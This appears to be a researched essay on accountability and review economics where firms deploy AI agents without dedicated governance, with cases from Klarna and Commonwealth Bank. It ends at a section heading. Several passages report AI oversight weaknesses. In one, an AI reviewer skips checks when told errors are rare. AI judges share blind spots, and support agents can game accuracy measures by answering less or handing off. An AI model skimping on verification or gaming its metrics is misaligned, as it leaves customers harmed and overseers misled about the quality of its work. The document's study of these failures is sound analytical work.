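# Automation Efficiency and Accountability in Organisations That Deploy AI Without Dedicated Governance

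## Efficiency, accountability and decision rights: the basic terms

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence to make or carry out decisions that employees used to handle, from blocking a suspicious card payment to answering a complaint. They do so mainly for efficiency, which means making the same decision at lower cost and in less time. This can weaken accountability, because when no employee made a decision, there may be no employee who can explain or correct it. A refund request is an ordinary example of both the efficiency gain and the accountability problem.

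Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a pair of boots arrived with a split seam. The order is 34 days old, and the shop allows refunds within 30 days. A clerk sees that the courier left the parcel in a depot for eight days, so she approves the refund. The shop has paid for ten minutes of her time, the customer has waited two days for her to get to the message, and a colleague might have refused.

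Now the shop gives the job to an AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out steps using software tools, with limited human involvement. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the date with the rule, and replies within seconds at any hour. Its permissions, meaning the data and systems it can read, change or delete, let it see orders and issue payments. The shop saves on wages and reduces waiting time, and the answers are probably more uniform than those several clerks would give.

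When a shop replaces its clerk, it can lose more than her processing of refunds. She could explain why she paid. She noticed the eight days in the depot, and if six split seams had come in that week, she might have told someone. If a manager thought her too generous, he could tell her and she would change her approach the next day. Her job description may have mentioned none of this, so a firm that counts only the wages saved can easily overlook it. The shop can rebuild part of it by keeping logs and telling the agent to flag odd cases, but somebody has to review them. The time and expertise needed to establish whether a refusal was right are the verification cost, and for a refund that may be most of the clerk's original ten minutes. Replacing her can also reduce resilience, an organisation's ability to keep working through a failure and recover from it. If the agent breaks down in the week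 before Christmas, the shop will want people who still know how to handle refunds.

### Accountability

Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin, introducing a handbook on accountability, observe that virtually every author produces a new definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a public administration paper that examines whether European Union officials answer to anybody, offers a narrow and practical one. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever can demand an account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

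Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens argues that it does, because this possibility, even if nobody imposes any consequences, distinguishes being answerable from volunteering information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman without formal power to punish can still win redress for a complainant, and because a forum may also approve or reward. A consequence can also be a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the decision.

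The refund clerk meets this test because her manager can ask why she paid after the deadline, find the answer poor, and retrain or discipline her. The agent can generate an explanation on request, but it has no pay or position to lose, so it does not meet the test. Switching it off corrects the system without holding anyone to account. The actor must therefore be either the manager who deployed the agent or the company as a whole (Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor).

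A complete log does not by itself create accountability. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Even if a shop stores every conversation its agent has had, nobody is accountable for them unless someone has the job of reading them and the standing to demand an explanation.

In a company, as in public office, accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, is judged on it and bears the consequences. For a particular AI system, that person is the named owner. Accountability works mostly after the event, although people who expect to explain a decision tend to take more care in making it. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system's decisions and have the power to correct or stop them. It can work sooner than accountability, but the firm has to give someone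 that power.

### Decision rights

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right, a term from economics, as the right to decide on an action and to take it. Inside an organisation, a decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, or to approve, override or stop it.

Their theory starts from the difficulty of moving knowledge between people. General knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, is easy to pass on, while specific knowledge, such as the quirks of one machine or the state of one depot this week, is hard to pass on. A firm can bring knowledge and authority together by sending the knowledge up to whoever decides, or by sending the authority down to whoever knows. Sending authority down creates a control problem, because the people who receive it have aims of their own. The firm must pay to measure,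 reward and supervise them, and must accept the bad decisions that these measures fail to prevent.

Jensen and Meckling draw the trade-off as two curves. Let *d* be the number of levels between the chief executive and the person who decides. As the decision right moves down towards the person with the relevant knowledge, the cost of poor information, *I(d)*, falls and the cost of conflicting aims, *A(d)*, rises. Their sum is lowest where −*I′(d)* = *A′(d)*, the point at which one further step down saves as much on information as it adds in conflict. Even there, the firm makes some bad decisions because of poor information and others because of conflicting aims.

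In a market, people with the right knowledge can buy the decision rights they value. Employees cannot trade theirs, so a firm has no automatic process for getting authority to those people, and a manager has to assign it and devise the controls. A firm that switches on an AI agent without much discussion has moved a decision right, even if nobody there thinks of it that way.

The refund agent has general knowledge, such as the order date, the price and the rule. It has information about what happened at the depot only if someone recorded it where the agent can read it. Afterwards, failing to do so will look like a trivial omission. Jensen and Meckling anticipated this complaint. Any single fact would have been easy to pass on, but someone would have had to know in advance that it would matter. The realistic alternative is to pass on a great many facts that mostly go unused. AI makes this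 considerably easier, since an agent can read far more records than any head office could, but it doesn't help with facts that nobody wrote down.

The control problem also changes. An AI agent does not work for a bonus, which removes one source of conflict. But its instructions may lead it to give fewer refunds when the shop wanted fair ones, and the manager who wrote those instructions still has a budget to meet.

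Accountability can also be separated from decision rights. IBM (2026) reported in June that two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers it surveyed were answerable for AI systems they did not fully control. In November, IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) reported that executives in charge of AI can see where the technology is working, but few control the investment decisions needed to act on it. That survey, conducted with Oxford Economics, covered 1,667 senior executives in 33 geographies, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). IBM sells AI products and advice on managing them, so it has an interest in the finding. The opposite mismatch arises when an agent has the authority to pay or refuse but no named owner is accountable for its decisions.

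### Advice, approval and acting alone

In large organisations, few people control every stage of a major decision. Jensen and Meckling, following earlier work by Eugene Fama and Jensen, separate the rights to propose and carry out a course of action from the rights to approve it and monitor what happens. The same separation helps describe how much of a decision a firm has handed to an AI system.

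An advisory AI system suggests an answer, and a person decides. For example, a clerk sees the order date, the rule and a suggested answer on her screen before making the decision. According to Fowler's *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, the software company SAP designs its internal systems along these lines, with AI automating repetitive tasks and supporting decisions while employees keep the final judgement.

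Where AI decides subject to approval, the agent settles on a refund and prepares the payment, which waits until a person confirms it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, an arrangement in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. (Companies use the phrase more freely. SAP applies it to its advisory systems.)

An AI system that acts alone proposes and pays the refund without anyone approving the individual case. People may still monitor it by sampling yesterday's refunds or watching the daily total, and they may be able to stop it. The shop then has human oversight without a human in the loop. It can also combine the arrangements through escalation, in which the AI system passes some cases, such as refunds above £200 or messages that mention an injury, to a person with authority to decide them. Passing an angry customer to an employee who can only apologise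 is not escalation, because that employee cannot decide the case.

Formal decision rights may not reflect who decides in practice. A clerk who confirms 400 refunds a day has the right to refuse any of them, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can leave the agent effectively deciding alone. A Drexel University professor writing in Stuff, a technology magazine, describes organisations whose staff are officially in the loop but get involved only once a price looks wrong or a customer complains. By then they can correct that one decision, but it often remains unclear who was responsible for it.

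### Dedicated governance and how many organisations have it

Somebody has to choose among these arrangements and keep them working. Dedicated governance means staff, a committee or a budget assigned specifically to overseeing an organisation's use of AI. The daily work includes keeping a list of the systems in use, finding an owner for each, setting permissions, testing before release, reading logs and complaints, and switching a system off when necessary. A board of directors sets limits on risk and asks for reports but does very little of this daily work, so figures about boards are weak evidence of whether anyone is doing it.

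The widest count is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors. Forty per cent report oversight of AI by the board or a committee, and 31% report a team or other resource dedicated to AI governance. That would leave about two-thirds with no dedicated governance on the public record. The 31% may overstate dedicated governance, because the resource these companies named most often was the data protection officer, who typically takes on AI in addition to an existing job. Measures closer to daily work are much less common, with 12.4% reporting a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems and 2.7% reporting a formal registry of their AI models.

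These figures measure what companies disclose. The researchers had a language model read annual reports, policies and websites and record a practice only where the text stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. A company that keeps a registry but never mentions it still counts among the 97.3% without one, so actual practice is probably somewhat better than the figures. The sample includes hardly any small organisations. Among the companies sampled, 16.4% of those worth $50 billion or more report independent AI ethics resources, against 6% of those worth less than $2 billion, so there is little reason to expect more governance in smaller organisations.

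For IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives in September. All worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026). Gibson's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports that 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, though only 26% had a board committee for it. The executives did not agree on who answers when an AI agent causes harm, and the most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, drew 17%. Companies may have picked different people, so this spread does not prove that any one company lacks an owner.

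*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 chief information security officers by IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. Between 15% and 19% of respondents, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. In companies with revenue under $1 billion, the security chief most often has the job (26%), so AI governance there is frequently an addition to other duties. In companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, a chief AI officer or head of AI most often has it (22%), but only 73 respondents came from companies of that size. Board committees on responsible AI were fully in place at 21% of these largest companies and 9% of the others.

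A written policy is more common than any of this, but it is weaker evidence of governance. EY (2026), which sells audit and consulting services, surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) found that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, yet 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems and 47% said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deadline. In a Drexel University survey of more than 500 data professionals, reported by Stuff, 41% said their organisation used AI agents in daily operations, but only 27% thought its governance mature enough to manage them.

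Businesses are adopting more AI governance, at least on paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, drew on a poll of business leaders conducted with the consultancy McKinsey and found that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Counting policies and committees does not show whether governance improves results.

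### The limits of case evidence

Surveys of this kind count governance structures. Case studies are needed to show how an unchecked decision can lead to a loss, but they are much weaker evidence of how often that happens.

Public data on AI incidents is selective. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Human editors review each submission, and Stanford HAI warns that coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events. The database also leaves out successful use, such as an agent that settles ten thousand refunds correctly. Recorded incidents rose by 55% in a year, but no one knows how many AI systems are in use. If deployments rose faster than that, the rate of recorded incidents per system fell.

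Company surveys do not supply the missing rate. In the AI Index survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025. In EY's survey, 36% had suffered one with material negative effects. In IBM's, 80% of executives said an incident had reached their board or senior leadership within the past year. The surveys differ in their samples, dates and questions. The AI Index uses a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, that requires actual harm of specified kinds, while IBM's wording also covered agent failures, data exposure and mistaken decisions.

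The cause of even a well-documented failure can be disputed. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. xAI presented the episode as a failure of content controls, while critics blamed the decision to weaken them. The filters were a form of control, and Stanford HAI's account leaves open who approved the change and whether anybody objected. A public AI failure, at xAI or any other company, is not enough on its own to show that nobody was overseeing the system.

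Case collections miss harms that build up slowly, because there is no incident to record. London Business School's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom* gives the example of a consulting firm whose AI agents save a great deal of time and may, over some years, lead it to hire fewer beginners. Responsibility for that harm could lie with the maker of the tool, the firm that deployed it or the clients who wanted lower costs. Case collections also miss successes that go unreported, and nobody yet knows which omission is larger.

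## When it pays a firm to skip checking

A firm that leaves an AI system unchecked is not always being negligent. Most of the system's decisions are right, so reviewing every one could easily cost the firm more than it loses to errors. The firm can use simple arithmetic to work out when review is worth the money, but it can do that arithmetic correctly, skip the review, and leave its customers much worse off.

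### What one review is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* the loss if the error stands, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of the review. A review prevents a loss only if the decision was wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it is worth *p* × *d* × *L*. Reviewing every decision of a given kind pays when *c* is less than *p* × *d* × *L*.

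Suppose an AI agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs $1.50. If a mistake on a refund costs $40, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $40, or $0.48, so the firm should skip it. If wrongly closing a customer's account costs $5,000, the same review saves an average of $60, so the firm should do it every time. At these rates, a review pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than $125.

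An average error rate of 2% can hide a lot of variation. If the agent is wrong about one refund in five when the courier's records are incomplete, reviewing each of those refunds is worth $4.80, and the firm should review them even though it skips the rest. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) builds a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The rule sends uncertain cases to a person according to the loss at stake. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when reviewers are scarce, the cheapest policy is to give them the cases with the largest expected saving after the cost of review. Each extra case then saves no more than the one before.

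Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Lonkar wants firms to record how often a reviewer changes a correct output, as well as the errors caught and missed. In the refund example, a reviewer who overturned 1% of correct decisions, at a cost of $40 each, would reduce the value of each review from $0.48 to about $0.09.

### Losses that fall on other people

The $5,000 in the example is the whole loss, whoever bears it. A payment company that closes a small trader's account by mistake may lose only some fees, while the trader loses a week's sales. If the company bears 2% of the loss, its share is $100 and a review is worth $1.20 to it. The review costs $1.50, so the company skips it. The company saves a net 30 cents per closure, and its customers lose an average of $58.80 per closure that the review would have prevented.

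A conscientious manager with a budget to meet would also decide to skip review. But review saves the company money once its share of the loss passes 2.5%, and compensation, lost business or a change in liability rules could easily raise the share above that level. The company may also underestimate its share, since customers who leave without complaining do not appear in the complaints figures.

### Errors that repeat

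Unlike a tired clerk, whose mistakes are scattered, a faulty software rule makes the same mistake every time it applies. Suppose a faulty rule gets 5% of 2,000 daily decisions wrong and nobody notices for 14 days. At 100 errors a day and $40 per error, the 1,400 errors cost $56,000. Halving the error rate would prevent 700 of them, as would noticing the problem a week sooner. Time to detection therefore matters as much as the error rate, though firms tend to quote only the error rate.

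Review is therefore worth more than the first calculation showed, because a reviewer who finds one bad refund may also find the rule behind it. If she has a 60% chance of catching each error, she would need to check about 33 randomly chosen decisions to find the first one, at a total cost of $50. Sampling can therefore pay where full review does not, and *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) works out how few decisions an auditor can check while keeping errors within a target.

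Errors can also feed on each other, as when an agent misreads an address and then acts on it in five other systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a small model of this. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* the strength with which unreviewed errors spread. The cost per action is then

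*r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

If errors do not spread, *β* is zero and the best policy is to review every action or none, as with the refunds and closures above. If they do spread, partial review can be cheapest even when a single review costs more than the harm it prevents. In the worked example, harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

However, the gain in that example is small. The result implies a *β* of about 1.28. If a review costs $3 and the harm is $1, full review costs $3.00 per action, no review costs $2.28, and the ideal mixture costs $2.22. The formula is a conceptual model not based on estimates, so it gives a reason to measure how errors spread but cannot be used to determine how much review a real firm needs.

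### Finding out the error rate

All these calculations need a value for *p*, which a firm cannot observe once it has stopped checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much checking a firm must do before it can safely stop. In Lijo's example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error in an AI draft, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to undo the damage if it gets out. Checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the firm must audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

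As a rule of thumb, the number of clean audits needed is three divided by the acceptable error rate, so it costs more to show that checking is unnecessary where errors are more expensive. In the earlier examples, skipping review of $40 refunds is sensible as long as the agent gets fewer than 6.25% wrong, and 48 clean audits would establish that for about $72. For $5,000 account closures, the threshold is 0.05%, which takes 6,000 clean audits and about $9,000. These figures are too low, because they assume that audits find every error, and the reviewer in the example finds only 60%.

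A firm that guesses how reliable its AI is should guess low. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Underrating the AI by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. These figures hold when the true error rate is well above the threshold. Overrating the AI is also harder to notice, because the worker looks faster and another department may be the one losing time.

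Lijo makes the same calculation for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 would handle it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about 25 wrong answers per hundred tasks, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade. The experiment does not show why consultants with GPT-4 got more answers wrong, and overtrust is only one possible explanation.

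### Two cost curves and four zones

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the question from a single firm to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling fast and the cost of verifying the result is not, so firms will deploy more and more unchecked work.

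In the core model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is *i* ÷ *K*, where *i* is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify is *w* × *t* ÷ *S*, where *w* is the wage, *t* is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert judge the work sooner. A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the wage, and can afford to verify it when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, *B*. These two tests sort tasks into four zones.

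| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short piece of code that a programmer can check in seconds |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A huge AI-written code base that passes its tests |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Restitching a split boot seam |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-up to back |

As *K* grows, tasks move out of the bottom two rows. The boot repair ends up in the safe zone and the investment decision in the runaway risk zone, where an AI system can produce a persuasive recommendation years before anyone knows if it was good. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots and image generators caught on first, since users can judge the output at a glance.

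A firm in the runaway risk zone could simply decline to automate. Catalini and colleagues explain why it often won't by having it choose the budget *B* that minimises

*C(B)* + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s(B)*)*A*,

where *C(B)* is spending on verification, *A* is the amount of work agents do, *s(B)* is the share of that work the firm can verify, and *τ* measures how closely the agents do what people wanted. The term that matters most is *ℓ*, the price the firm pays for the harm its unverified work causes. If *ℓ* is close to zero, the second half of the expression vanishes and the cheapest choice is to verify as little as possible. The payment company that bears 2% of its customers' losses is in this position.

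Competition strengthens the incentive to skip checking. Buyers often cannot tell whether work has been verified, so a firm that checks carefully may struggle to charge more for it, and a careless firm can undercut it. Careful checking also produces tools and precedents that help rivals who paid nothing for them. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for expert verification where failure is expensive to them, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

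### What the model derives and what it assumes

Some of the results follow strictly from the set-up. With the wage held fixed, the share of tasks worth automating is *w* × *K* until it reaches 100%, so enough computing power makes every task worth automating. The share of work that is both automated and verified can never exceed the share that people have the budget to verify. A bigger verification budget, more experience or faster feedback can raise that share but never lower it. The proofs are correct and take a few lines each, because the assumptions are already close to the conclusions.

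The main assumption is that the costs of automation and verification diverge. Computing power appears in the formula for the cost of automation but not in the one for verification, so as computing power grows, the first cost must fall while the second need not. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given and estimate none of them. They also assume how employers will respond to automation in a separate equation, where human experience shrinks as automation removes the junior work that builds it. Their account of why firms underspend on verification comes from a later part of the paper, which they describe as a sketch ahead of a full formal treatment. This matters less because the payment company example leads to the same result through arithmetic and a familiar point about costs that fall on others.

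The formula for verification is also questionable. It multiplies the wage by the time until the outcome is known, on the reasoning that whoever approves a decision remains responsible until then. That is plausible for an investment in a start-up. But a reviewer with the right records could identify a mistaken account closure in ten minutes, even if the customer would not have complained for three months. The formula therefore overstates how hard many office decisions are to verify, which makes the runaway risk zone look larger than it is.

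The paper's headline measure, the "measurability gap", is also flawed. It is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose each share is 60%, but only 40% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet a fifth of all tasks are automated with no affordable check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the unverified tasks, but their equation for how agents drift from human intentions uses the gap, so it would show no drift in this case.

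The claim that human time limits verification is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once a machine can measure it, as with an automatic test of a piece of code. "Verification" then covers only what machines cannot yet check, which leaves it to people. It is unclear how much of this work remains and whether it shrinks as quickly as automation spreads.

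Checking still takes a lot of time in some professional work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on real occupational tasks, found that an expert needed 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. Lijo points out that if an expert reviews everything, the work cannot go more than about 3.7 times faster, even if the AI answers instantly and never errs. This limit disappears if the expert stops reviewing or another AI system reviews instead.

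### AI checking AI

Catalini and colleagues allow for this. In an extended version of their model, the cost to verify is the lower of the human cost and the cost of an AI check, and the cost of an AI check falls as computing power grows. The two cost curves then no longer diverge, and the rest of the argument depends on that divergence. But they argue that an AI checker built like the AI worker has the same blind spots and will accept the same plausible mistakes, so firms would record more verified work while its real quality fell. They model this as a penalty that multiplies the rate of drift, and they assume the penalty is much larger than one.

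There is good evidence that AI systems share blind spots, but not for a penalty of any particular size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (zero would mean no relationship), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual statistical conversion, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

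Earlier work supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Changing the type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to go wrong in the same places when used as judges. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training and overly literal reading of instructions.

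Catalini and colleagues advise firms to check AI work with a varied set of models. Buying the second model from a different company is probably not enough. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three from Google. Adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence but did not guarantee better verdicts. On the first set of questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better. All these studies measure whether judges err together. A firm needs to answer a related but different question, whether a checker misses the worker's errors.

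An AI checker can also miss errors because it checks too little. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs drafted by another AI system, with instructions that counted each lookup of a source figure as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. No errors got through when Lijo told the reviewer the true rate. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Using the times in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the problem was skipped lookups rather than an inability to recognise errors. Telling it to treat the claimed rate as unverified made little difference. This was a small test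 of one model, but a firm that gives its AI checker an outdated accuracy figure could have the same problem.

Some automatic checks avoid shared blind spots because they do not rely on a model's judgement. If software misreads a payment on a bank statement as a receipt, the running balance no longer adds up, and checking the arithmetic costs the firm almost nothing. Lonkar recommends such checks for financial documents but warns that wrong figures can add up by coincidence. Many decisions, such as whether to close a customer's account, cannot be checked this way.

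Where only another model can do the checking, shared blind spots reduce *d*, the chance of catching an error, but the check still has value. Suppose an AI check costs $0.02 and catches 20% of errors. It is worth $0.16 on a $40 refund and $20 on a $5,000 account closure, so it pays on both, including the refunds that were not worth a person's time. After the AI check, 1.6% of closures are still wrong. If a person can catch 60% of those errors, human review is still worth $48 per closure. But a firm that believed its AI checker caught 99% of errors would value human review at $0.60 per closure and cancel it. Even if the firm bore the whole loss itself, it would end up about $38.50 worse off per closure than when people did all the checking.

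## Automated customer service and the loss of trust

Customers who give up without complaining can make an automated service look better than it is. Firms that replace service staff with AI often judge the result by how many conversations the system closes and how many calls never reach an employee, and both numbers rise when customers give up.

### How service measures hide failure

Containment is the share of conversations that end without reaching a member of staff. Deflection is the number of calls or messages that staff would otherwise have answered. Neither measure shows whether customers got what they needed.

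Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop's AI agent. It solves 380 problems, 300 customers ask for a person, and 320 give up. The shop reports containment, the share of conversations that end without staff, of 70%. If the shop then hides the button for reaching a person and 200 of the 300 give up too, containment rises to 90%, although the agent still solves only 380 problems.

The figure of 380 is close to what customers report. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people to recall a recent service episode. Chatbots had resolved 34–42% of requests, and live agents about 79–87%. But more than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who dealt with a live agent. People may remember bad service best, so the true gap in resolution rates could be smaller. Still, a firm that measured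 only waiting times would conclude that its chatbot provided better service than its live agents.

Some chatbots fail because they lack authority. Kagan and colleagues point out that a firm may not authorise its chatbot to handle certain requests, such as large financial transactions. If the shop's agent cannot make exceptions to the 30-day limit, it will only repeat the rule to the customer with the split boots, however well it understands her. Routine requests do not have this problem, so the customers who get stuck are mostly those who need someone to make a decision, and the shop counts them as contained if they give up.

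Accuracy figures can mislead in a similar way. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on training AI support agents, warns that an agent can keep its rate of false statements low by answering less, asking more questions or handing cases over. The paper therefore adds a separate test of whether the outcome met the customer's need, which an agent fails if it ignores a request for a person. This test measures the right thing, but another AI model does the judging and may share some of the agent's blind spots.

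### Klarna's AI assistant, 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claims for automated service. In February 2024, it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of the company's customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected profit to improve by $40 million.

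Klarna also published measures of quality. It said customer satisfaction matched that of human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11. These are better measures than containment, but they can still make an AI system look better than it is if it gets the easy cases.

An AI assistant can score higher than human agents even as overall customer satisfaction falls. Suppose human agents average 4.6 out of 5 on easy chats and 3.8 on hard ones, and two-thirds of chats are easy. The overall average is 4.33. If an AI assistant takes over the easy chats and scores 4.0, it beats the human agents, who now average 3.8 because they handle only hard chats, but the overall average drops to 3.93. Klarna may have adjusted for the difficulty of chats, but a simple comparison of averages would not. A fall in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous,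 because customers who give up do not ask again.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Siemiatkowski now wanted customers to know that there would "be always a human if you want". The company began recruiting students, professionals and entrepreneurs as service agents in a pilot, partly to replace the thousands of outsourced workers it already used.

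Many people took this as a retreat from AI, but the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, a spokesperson told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. Klarna also kept its policy of not replacing most employees who left. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). In the same article, an analyst at the research firm Forrester said Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

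Accounts differ on whether anyone lost a job. Customer Experience Dive wrote that Klarna had laid off workers. In February, CX Foundation (2026) reported Siemiatkowski's reply that nobody at Klarna had lost a job, because the company had used less outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled. The disagreement may be over whether to count people who worked for Klarna's contractors. Siemiatkowski also said that AI would not fully replace human customer service.

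Klarna has since extended its use of AI. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna (2026) reported second-quarter revenue up 27% on a year earlier, which shows no obvious sign of lost trust. But total revenue is a poor test of trust, since most people probably choose Klarna at a checkout and seldom need its support.

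Klarna monitored the assistant by tracking satisfaction and repeat inquiries, and people continued to handle about a third of chats. By Siemiatkowski's account, the company's mistake was giving too much weight to cost.

### Commonwealth Bank and the calls that kept coming

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quoted a spokesman as saying the technology was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help".

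The bank and its staff disagreed about whether the bot had reduced calls. The bank said it had cut them by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* calls the claim "an outright lie". Union members said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

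In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the 45 employees. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the employees could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. The bank's statement admitted a mistake about staffing but did not settle the dispute over calls.

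Both accounts of the calls could be true. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while other causes added 3,000, staff would still receive 1,000 more calls a week than before. A figure for calls avoided relies on an estimate of how many calls staff would have received without the bot, but a manager planning shifts needs to know how many they still receive.

Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it looks too small to justify the cuts. At 38 hours a week, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours. If they spent only half that time on the phone, the 2,000 calls would have to average about 26 minutes each to fill it, and the bank said the bot was handling simple queries. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could manage with fewer staff, but the people answering the phones could see that it didn't have enough.

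The published dispute is about the bank's staffing decision, and nobody in it claims that the bot gave customers wrong answers. The decision got outside scrutiny because the union could demand an explanation and take the matter to a tribunal.

### Cursor's invented policy

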